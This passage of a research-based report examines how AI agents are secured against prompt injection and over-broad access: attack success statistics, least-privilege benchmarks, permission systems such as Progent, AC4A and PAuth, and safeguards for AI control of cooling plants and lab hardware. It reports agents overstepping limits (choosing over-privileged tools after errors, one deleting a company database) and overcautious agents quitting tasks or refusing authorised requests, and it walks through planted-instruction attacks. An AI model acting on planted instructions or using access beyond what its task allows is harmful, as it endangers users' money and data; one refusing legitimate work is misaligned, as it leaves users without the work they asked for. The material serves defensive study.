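A more serious limitation is that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. An attacker with a subscription can tune attacks on the model he wants to defeat. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed the effect of tailoring attacks to their target in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where attacks adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of those defences had found attack success rates near zero.

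### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker needs only one success and can often try many times, for instance by sending the same email to every employee of a company. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It is 99.8% at the 5.83% rate measured for Codex's Auto-review, and about 9% at a rate of 0.09%. Even with the result of zero in 720, the chance over 100 attempts could be 34% if the true rate were at the top of its range.

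Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the risk if a message that fails once keeps failing against the same model, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure. Averages also hide differences between attacks. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios that worked almost every time, and an attacker who found one of those would probably succeed on the first attempt. Failed attempts can raise an alarm only if somebody is looking for them.

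Lower attack success rates are progress, and they can justify wider access where a successful attack would do limited damage that the company can repair. They are a poor reason to grant access to something much more valuable. Suppose a company's email assistant faces 100 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $10,000. The chance of at least one success is about 63%, so the expected loss, counting only one success a year, is about $6,300. A new model then cuts the success rate to 0.1%, and the company responds by letting the assistant make payments of up to $1 million. The chance of at least one success falls to about 9.5%, but the expected loss rises to about $95,000 if the attacker takes the full $1 million.

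The company could use the better model and still give the assistant no access to payments, or let it pay only suppliers a person has already approved. An attacker who gets past the model then gains much less. A prompt-injection test doesn't measure the risk of an attacker taking over an employee's account, as may have happened at Binance, but these limits help in that case too.

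## Experiments on restricting agents to what a task needs

An email assistant that can pay only approved suppliers is safer than one that can pay anyone, but someone has to write that limit, and the assistant's next task may need a different one. Researchers have tried two main ways to fit an agent's access to each task. One is to get the agent to pick the least powerful tool that will do the job. The other is to have software outside the model refuse everything the task doesn't need.

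### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents choose, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with more authority than the task needs. In one task, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool changes that field and sends the usual notifications, while a more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that every tool could complete its task alone, so an agent never needs a more powerful one.

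The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as the server being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry, try another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Of GPT-5.2's 53 cases, 48 followed a failure. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. In the other five, it started with a powerful tool. PocketOS's agent also looked for a token only after it met an error. The simulation may encourage switching to powerful tools more than real systems do, because its powerful tools never fail.

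General safety training did little to reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate safety test, one model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged tool use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests apparently doesn't teach a model to choose less privileged tools for ordinary tasks.

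Telling models to follow least privilege reduced their over-privileged choices, but it helped less after repeated failures. Training models to choose tools carefully worked better. Yang and colleagues trained models on examples of careful tool use, then rewarded them most for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them most for using a powerful tool without trying an ordinary one. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used more privilege than it needed fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

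### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried an easier remedy. In October they ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a note to each tool's description that gave the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Other runs used the least-privilege instruction alone, the instruction with the notes, or neither. As a control, they tried notes of the same length that gave each tool's response time instead.

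The privilege notes reduced over-privileged choices on seven of the eight models, and the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost none to begin with. The response-time notes reduced them on no model, so the content of the notes mattered. But the benchmark's measure makes the notes look more effective than they were. It stops counting once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each of those tools would work on a second call. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show the difference:

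| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With the notes alone, the agent typically tried more ordinary tools once each and then used a powerful one anyway. The instruction also included advice to retry at the same level, which seems to account for much of its advantage.

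A low rate of over-privileged choices can also mean that the agent gives up early. Without notes or instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and reported that it couldn't continue. Stopping there is safe and easy for a user to correct, but it doesn't show that an agent can do the work with less access.

A model's rate also depends on the setup. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%, partly because the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Neither study included the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may choose better.

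An agent must also recognise which requests it has permission to carry out. *SudoBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about who had authorised what, the models could not distinguish the two requests and handled only 5.8% of pairs correctly. When the models were given the source of each instruction, their score on the prompt-injection pairs this information was meant to help with rose from 6.2% to 49.6%. They then refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorised ones. The information made the models much safer, but users may try to switch the protection off if their agent refuses about two in five legitimate requests.

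### Rules on tool calls: Progent

If agents can't reliably limit themselves, software can check their tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool under set conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow a messaging tool only when the recipient is Alice. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches neither. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try another way.

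A language model writes the rules, in these steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model writes an initial set of rules from the user's request.
2. As the agent works, the model proposes new rules to fit what the agent has found.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new rules with the old ones.
4. If the new rules only remove permissions, Progent applies them automatically. If they allow even one call that the old rules didn't, they need approval.

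Progent accepts new rules without approval only if every call they allow is already allowed under the current rules. The model can propose any rules, and a prompt injection may influence the proposal, but the agent gains no new permission until a person or a preset policy approves it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, travel, messaging and office work. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it checked the agent's calls. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent, and only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

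These results are weaker evidence about the solver than they seem. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the comparison in step 3 stopped nothing. Nearly all the protection came from the rules the model wrote. The initial rules, with no later changes, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. A distracted office worker might do worse, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's study.

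Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. If a user asks an agent to buy the best printer, a seller can plant text that makes its own printer look best, and Progent's rules will allow the purchase. Because Progent checks only tool calls, it also doesn't stop the agent from giving the user false information.

### Rules on resources: AC4A

Permission to use a calendar tool usually covers the whole calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. Each application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, might have years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action. Permission to read October 2026 covers 15 October, but it doesn't let the agent read November or delete anything.

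When an agent makes a call, the application lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted and allows the call only if none are left. Suppose an agent has permission to read only January's events and asks for events from 1 January to 15 February. It lacks permission for the February dates, so AC4A refuses the call and can show the user which permission is missing.

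AC4A also works with agents that use a web browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for. Parts that nobody has linked to a permission stay visible, which keeps headings and menus usable but gives up fail-safe defaults.

The system also depends on each application to describe its calls correctly. If a calendar call is described as reading only January but also reads February, the agent can read February too. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. These case studies show that the method can work with real websites, but they don't measure how many attacks it would stop or how many tasks it would disrupt.

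### Permission for one exact action: PAuth

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, set a stricter standard. OAuth is the usual way for a person to let one online service act for them on another. Under OAuth, an agent asked to send $100 to Bob gets a general permission to transfer money, so it could also send other amounts to other people. They point out that a spending limit doesn't solve this, because a $500 limit would still let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

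Their system, PAuth, treats the request itself as the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account:

1. The user signs the request, and each bank receives a copy.
2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the request into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which call the bank should expect.
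3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300. Chase checks the signature, divides $1,200 by four and makes the payment.

If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first. The banks' models never read emails or web pages, so text planted there can't influence step 2.

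Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 634 calls that departed from the user's request, for instance by changing an amount or recipient. PAuth stopped all of them pending the user's approval. All 100 legitimate tasks ran without an approval prompt when the request spelled out every detail. Only 71 did so in their original wording, because the other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file. Real users often write requests like those 29, so the tests suited PAuth.

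The translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, and each service has to pay for its own translation. Sharma and colleagues didn't report the delay in seconds. Users also give up some privacy, because every service involved sees the text of the request.

Other systems change what the agent can use as it works. Parkinson and colleagues describe two, MiniScope and AgenTRIM. MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and enforces those that fit the task, while AgenTRIM limits the tools available at each step. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide high-risk tools until a trusted source has authorised their use. An agent asked to summarise an email then has no sending tool that an instruction planted in the email could exploit. In their tests, planted instructions triggered a hidden high-risk tool only when the attacker could forge the authorisation.

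### A worked example: "pay this invoice"

Suppose a bookkeeper gives an agent an invoice for €1,840 from a printing company, due on 18 December 2026, and writes "pay this invoice". The agent has a payment tool that takes an invoice number, an account, a currency, an amount and a payment date. A rule in the style of Progent could read:

```
allow pay_supplier when
    invoice_number == "HP-2041"
    and account == "DE-4417"
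    and currency == "EUR"
    and amount <= 1840
    and payment_date <= 20261218
```

This limits the payee, the amount and the date of the payment, but not the number of payments. Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call, so an identical second call would also pass. The permission also does not end on 18 December, because an agent could make the call in January and enter a December date.

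Two limits outside the rule fill these gaps. The payment service can record that HP-2041 has been paid and reject any later request to pay it. It has to record and pay in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both succeed. The agent's credential can also be set to expire at the end of 18 December.

The company can put limits in the credential itself. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), one type of token lists the actions and resources it covers, and a stricter type also works only with a private key. The stricter type behaved correctly in all eight checks, including one with a stolen token and no key. A thief who copied the token from the bookkeeper's computer would also need the key to use it.

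With the rule and both outside limits in place, and no other permissions, the results would be:

| What happens | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The agent enters €18,400 by mistake | Refused, because the amount is too high |
| A planted instruction tells the agent to pay another account | Refused, because the account is wrong |
| The agent gets no confirmation and pays again | Refused by the payment service, although the rule allows it |
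| A planted instruction tells the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger | Refused, because no rule allows email |
| The agent pays €184 by mistake | Allowed |
| The printing company never delivered the order | Allowed |
| A criminal forged the invoice and put his own account number on it | Allowed, if the rule copied the account from the invoice |

The €184 mistake is easy to prevent by requiring the exact amount, unless the company wants the agent to be able to take a discount.

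The forged invoice is harder to stop, because the agent does exactly what the bookkeeper asked. The rule checks the payment against the invoice, but the invoice itself is false. PAuth would not solve this alone. The phrase "this invoice" doesn't give the account or amount, so the agent would have to fill them in from the document, and the bookkeeper would have to confirm the new wording. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review each request carefully, but a bookkeeper who doesn't know the printer's account number could do so and still approve the payment. Iyer and Babu likewise list forged authorisation, and wrong details passed to an authorised tool, among the problems their method can't stop.

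A better rule would take the account number from a supplier record that somebody verified before the invoice arrived, so the forged invoice would fail because its number doesn't match. The agent must not be able to edit that record, or the criminal could first get it to change the number by sending a false notice that the printer had changed banks. Checking the invoice against an order and a delivery note would also catch the undelivered goods. These are ordinary accounting controls, and the company needs them whether an agent or a person makes the payment.

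### Who writes the rules

The invoice rule takes a few minutes to write, which is too long if the agent handles hundreds of different requests a day. People can write good rules when they have time. On ASB, hand-written Progent rules stopped every attack, while 3.9% of attacks succeeded against the model's rules. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing such policies by hand is error-prone, and that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete.

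People's time is better spent on rules that apply to every task, such as one that forbids the agent to pay any account outside the supplier record. Progent checks these permanent rules before the ones for the current task, so nothing the model writes can override a prohibition. A mistake in a permanent rule affects every task, but the company can test the rule once and keep it.

Deriving permissions from the user's request saves even more work. PAuth does this most strictly, so a task is interrupted when the request leaves something out, as happened in 29 tasks. Progent uses a model that can infer what is missing, but the inference may be wrong. Most of its failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell these tools apart without knowing which to trust.

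Researchers have begun to test models' ability to write permissions as a separate skill. In AuthBench, described by Parkinson and colleagues, models are told to follow least privilege and must produce the smallest set of permissions for a task. A test like this has to measure both excess and missing permissions, because a model could avoid excess by granting almost nothing, and the agent would then fail at its work. (Sharma and colleagues' benchmark for PAuth, also called AuthBench, tests whether a system enforces permissions correctly.)

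Letting a model both write and approve permissions is the most convenient arrangement, and AC4A offers it as one of four ways to handle a refusal. In the two most cautious modes, the agent asks the user for permission or suggests a way round the restriction. In the third, a model drafts the missing permission and the user approves it. In the fourth, called YOLO, the system grants whatever permission the model infers and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all", apart from the record it keeps.

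### When nobody can know a task's needs in advance

A request may not reveal every permission it needs, as with the GitLab issue that depended on another, and an attacker can exploit this. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the agent now also needs to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

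The legitimate instruction and the attack both arrive by email and require new permissions. The solver can detect that the permissions would grow, but not whether the user would want them to. If the system refuses every expansion, the agent can't finish Alice's list, but if it approves them all, the agent may send out the contents of the inbox.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent's access grows and shrinks during a task. In its example, a coding assistant has a broad GitHub token that lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but its next task may be to repair the code, which permanent read-only access wouldn't allow.

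Under this proposal, the agent starts with a small set of permissions. It can temporarily gain more, up to a limit the owner sets. Each addition expires automatically and uses part of a budget that refills over time. The agent can never hold certain combinations of permissions, however much of its budget remains. In the proposal's example, the agent can't have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two at once.

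In that example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The longest loan is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can borrow read access for an hour but write access for only 20 minutes. The price per minute is

weight of all borrowed permissions × 1 ÷ (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the price is 1.5 times the weight. With two it is three times the weight, and the system refuses any request that would complete the set. Repeated requests add a surcharge.

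In a simulated repair, the agent borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access for six minutes at a total of 14 units a minute, including the surcharge, and returns both. The repair costs

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units and left the agent with write access for more than three times as long.

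The simulation also includes an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent borrow access to private repositories, one each minute, to publish their contents. The price rises until the agent can't afford the ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories, during a task meant to summarise some public issues. Meanwhile, the system blocks the agent from publishing anything, and keeps the block in place after the access to private code ends because the agent may still have that code in its working memory.

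The fixed prohibition, not the budget, prevented the leak in this attack. The agent held eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them, and would have leaked them if it had been able to publish. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend that irreversible actions be forbidden or need approval each time. However, the prohibition also blocks a programmer who wants to move private code into a public project.

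The scheme works only if the agent gets all its access through the system that issues the loans. A forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would let an agent bypass the budget and the prohibitions. It is also unclear whether the prices would make agents more careful. In the October experiment on ToolPrivBench, showing agents the cost of each tool mostly delayed their use of powerful tools. A budget that could run out, which that experiment lacked, might have a stronger effect.

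### When several agents' permissions combine

Agents with separate permissions can still leak data when they work together. Suppose one agent reads payroll records and writes summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and sends reports to clients. Each has sensible permissions, but if the first includes individual salaries in a summary, the second may send them to a client. An attacker could also cause this by planting an instruction for either agent.

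Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review should therefore cover what an agent can bring about through other agents. He draws a map with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. To keep the map manageable, he includes only pairs whose permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two different resources is

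F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where F runs from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources, and D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both. For resources in different departments, D is 0 and the distance is F/2. For resources in the same department, D is 1 and the distance is F/8. If both permissions concern the same resource, the distance is zero.

This measure can miss the payroll leak. When agents are connected only through a shared resource, it compares what the first can write with what the second can read. If the folder is the only item on each list, the distance is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the arrow. If the agents could also message each other, the measure would compare all their permissions and probably flag the pair. Parisel leaves the shared resource to ordinary access controls, so the company would have to restrict or check the folder separately.

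When all the agents work for one user, the company can treat them as a single agent. Shi and colleagues did this by applying one set of Progent rules to a coordinator and six specialists. The rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. The elastic scheme similarly makes an agent and its helpers share one budget and one record of what they have read, so the agent can't escape a prohibition by passing the job to a helper.

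Neither method covers agents that belong to different owners, because those agents have no common rule-writer or budget. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents, name limits on combined actions as one of the two main remaining gaps. Until better tools exist, a company can at least list every place where one agent writes and another reads, and check what passes through the ones that lead outside.

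## AI control of cooling plants, laboratory instruments and robots

Limits on actuators must specify what happens after a refusal as well as which commands to refuse, because physical equipment keeps running. If the software refuses an agent's command to slow a pump, the pump continues at its old speed, and pressure may build up while the agent looks for an alternative. When software refuses an agent's payment, by contrast, the money stays where it was and somebody can resolve the problem later.

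### How equipment differs from data

Railway restored PocketOS's database two or three days after an agent deleted it. Some physical damage can also be repaired, such as a burst pipe, but no one can replace a worker's hand or a tissue sample that took months to grow. Testing on a copy is also less useful for physical equipment than for data, because a simulated plant leaves out much of the real one's wear, leaks and faulty sensors.

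Delays can make a controller overshoot, a kind of failure that is rare in office software. Each command looks reasonable when it is sent, but the controller is working from old readings, like someone who turns up a slow shower, feels no change, turns it up again and soon gets scalded. The tolerable delay depends on the equipment. The water in a large cooling system changes temperature over minutes, but a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in the two seconds a person might need to reach the stop button.

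For an agent that edits files, stopping is nearly always safe. Stopping the cooling in a data centre is dangerous, because the servers go on giving off heat. Suppose a hall holds 4,000 cubic metres of air and servers that draw one megawatt. Warming that much air by one degree takes about 4.8 megajoules, so if nothing else absorbed the heat, the air would warm by 10°C in

10 × 4.8 MJ ÷ 1 MW = 48 seconds.

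The racks, the walls and the water in the pipes absorb a lot of heat, so the actual temperature rise is slower. But anyone who takes control away from the agent still needs something else ready to run the cooling. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, the agent has no access until somebody grants it, but the plant also needs a default controller.

Equipment can also injure people nearby, who may have had no say in its use. Driverless cars are the most familiar example. Factories have traditionally kept robots behind fences to prevent such injuries, but humanoid robots are attractive largely because they could work in spaces designed for people.

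### Interlocks and hard limits

An interlock makes an action impossible unless a condition holds. For example, a press can't close while its guard is open. A hard limit caps a quantity regardless of the command. For example, a relief valve opens above a certain pressure, and a steel stop keeps an arm from swinging into a walkway. In the loss formula, both remove harmful actions from those the agent can take, and neither depends on the agent's judgement or on the network.

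Software enforces many industrial limits, and these are only as secure as access to that software. Anyone who can reprogram a plant's controller can raise a pressure limit stored in it, but changing the relief valve requires manual work on site. Sending settings to the controller and reprogramming it should therefore require different credentials, and an agent that runs a plant rarely needs the ones for reprogramming.

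According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, left out hardware interlocks it had used in an earlier model and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The earlier model had one of the same software faults, but there it blew fuses and hurt nobody, because the hardware stopped the beam.

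Fixed limits do not prevent all damage, however. A controller can wear out a pump by switching it on and off a hundred times an hour without exceeding any pressure limit. Two robot arms can collide while each stays within its permitted angles. Owners also need limits on how fast and how often a setting may change, and on what machines may do at the same time. These limits usually have to be in software.

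### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling plants are the best-documented case of an AI system moving from advice to control. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that this arrangement ended because operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They said they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

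By August 2018 the AI was setting the controls directly in several data centres. It wasn't a language model and had no general-purpose tools. It repeated one cycle every five minutes:

1. The system, which ran in the cloud, took a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system dropped any action that broke its safety constraints or in which it had little confidence, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
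4. It sent that action to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checked the action against a separate set of constraints, then carried it out.

A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. Approving each one would have recreated the work the operators wanted to get rid of, and would probably have caused the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw among programmers.

DeepMind lists eight safety mechanisms in place of that approval:

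| Mechanism | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions the AI isn't confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud, against limits the operators wrote, and again at the plant |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state after a breach |
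| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Let ordinary automation run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators end AI control at any time |

The second check at the plant is probably the most valuable of these. It still works if the cloud system is faulty or an attacker has taken it over, provided the attacker can't also change the plant's limits. But if the operators had put the same wrong temperature into both lists, both checks would have passed a bad action. Uncertainty estimation gives weaker protection because it depends on the AI's estimate of its own error, and a neural network can make wrong predictions with high confidence in conditions missing from its training data.

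The last four rows cover what happens when AI control has to end, which the owners in the database cases had barely planned for. Smooth transfer matters because, if the AI has been running the pumps in an unusual pattern, an abrupt return to the standard pattern could strain the equipment.

Gamble and Gao write that the system operated safely, but they don't report how often the plants rejected an action or fell back to ordinary automation. As employees, they also had reason to present the system favorably. Their account is good evidence of how Google designed the protections, but much weaker evidence of how each one performed.

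When the AI began controlling the cooling plants directly, they used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later, the figure was around 30%. DeepMind attributes the improvement to growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period. That may be right, but the 30% is a trailing twelve-month figure, which can keep rising for months after a sudden improvement as older, worse months drop out of it. DeepMind also published no comparison with similar plants that the AI didn't control.

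Google let the AI act without approval but restricted it to a narrower operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. An owner can loosen either the approval requirement or the operating range while keeping the other strict.

There is little public evidence about Google's cooling AI since 2018. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google uses it across its worldwide fleet, and credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% improvement in power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use. Both percentages match DeepMind's 2016 announcement of the recommendation system, so they don't show what direct control has achieved since. The 15% figure also can't be right as the magazine states it. Google's average ratio was already about 1.12 in 2016, and a 15% cut would bring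 it to 0.95, meaning a data centre would use less energy than the computers inside it. DeepMind's original claim applied only to the overhead, the part of the ratio above 1.

Tests outside Google's own buildings produced smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The AI cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The buildings and baselines differed from Google's, so the smaller savings don't mean the technology got worse, but a plant owner shouldn't expect 30%. These accounts don't report whether Google widened the AI's operating range as planned.

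### Final control and one-way data flows

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run plants, pipelines and power grids. The agencies tell owners to understand the risks AI adds, ask whether a plant needs it at all, test and govern it, and build in oversight and failsafes.

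The agencies say that people are responsible for safety and that a person should be involved in critical decisions. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in a plant. An AI system should also be able to fail without interrupting essential operations.

They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system over designs that give an outside system standing access to the plant. The strictest version is a data diode, hardware with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An attacker who takes over the AI system can then read the plant's data but can't send commands to the plant.

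Google's two cooling systems compare with this advice as follows:

| Advice | Recommendations, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person keeps final control | Yes, for every change | Yes, through the override, but nobody approves each change |
| The plant can run without the AI | Yes | Yes, on ordinary automation |
| Data flows outwards only | Possible, because operators entered the settings | No, because commands have to come in |

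Better engineering can't remove the conflict in the last row, because a system in the cloud can't control a plant over a link that carries data only outwards. Google accepted an inward connection and relied on the plant's own checks to limit what could come through it. An attacker in the cloud system could still have picked the worst settings those checks allowed, perhaps wasting energy or wearing out pumps, so the risk depended on how strict they were.

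A plant owner can avoid a standing connection from outside by running the AI model on a computer inside the plant's network. Data for training can still leave through a one-way data diode. New versions of the model still have to enter the network, but staff can inspect and install them a few times a year, which is far easier to supervise than a command arriving from outside every five minutes.

The agencies' advice in the first row depends on what "involved" means. Requiring a person to approve every change would rule out the 2018 system and even a household thermostat. It makes more sense to require approval for unusual or irreversible actions, such as shutting down a chiller, and an override for the rest. The override works only if operators notice trouble in time and still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that staff who depend on AI can lose that skill. Google's plants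 fall back first on ordinary automation, which gives operators time. An owner can keep both the automation and the operators' skill in working order by switching the AI off on a schedule.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Google's engineers fitted one AI system to cooling plants they knew well, but language-model agents can now operate equipment they have never encountered. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting agents to any device that has a programming interface. MHS works with other companies' models as well as Claude.

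The standard is built around a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver offers simple commands for reading and writing values, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The owner adds notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't reveal, like the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses the commands and notes to produce a reference file for the agent, listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

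Separating read commands from write commands supports least privilege, since an agent that only monitors an experiment needs no write commands. With an enforced limit, the system can also refuse a command. If a heater's limit is 60°C and the agent asks for 95°C, the command should fail, whatever the agent's reasons.

Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement where that check takes place. If the driver does it, the limit is in software, and an agent could bypass it by reaching the heater another way, such as through the manufacturer's own program. A limit built into the heater would prevent this. The numbers can also be wrong. Whether owners write the notes themselves or have an agent interview them and write the notes, an owner who misremembers how far an arm reaches gets a limit that looks official but doesn't protect anyone. Somebody should check the file against the manual and test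 the limits on the device before an agent uses it.

When a task is long, or too fast for a model to reason about each step, the agent can write a script that runs a series of commands. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera how the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. A script like this is easier to approve than commands the agent improvises, because a person can test it and it will follow the same steps next time. But it will also follow those steps when something unexpected is in the way, and it will do so faster than anyone can intervene, so the limits have to apply to every command in the script.

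Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia research campus, and the other early users are mostly laboratories and equipment makers:

- Genentech, a biotechnology company, automated a routine protein measurement that needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before, with instruments attached to three incompatible computers.
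- At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.
- Universal Robots and Doosan Robotics, which make robot arms, plan to support the standard or are testing it.

These are partners' results in Anthropic's own announcement, and they concern speed and convenience. They don't show how often a limit blocked an agent's command, which would be the most useful number for deciding how much access to grant.

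In Genentech's trial, foam in the samples caused errors that Claude treated as software bugs until researchers explained that the problem was physical. An agent that misdiagnoses a problem may keep retrying and use up the sample, much as PocketOS's agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting storage. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

Much of the safety work on MHS has yet to be done. Anthropic plans to build safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and to publish guidance when it releases the standard as open source. It hasn't explained how MHS would prevent two devices from colliding when each is within its own limits, although one early user at the University of Washington programmed collision-free handovers between an arm and a liquid handler.

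The standard's main attraction, its speed, may also be a risk. Connecting laboratory equipment used to take specialists weeks or months, and MHS cuts that to hours or minutes. Anthropic's Kemeny told Fortune (2026) that in future scientists will buy a device and "out of the box it works". The slower method involved someone who knew the equipment and had time to consider what could go wrong.

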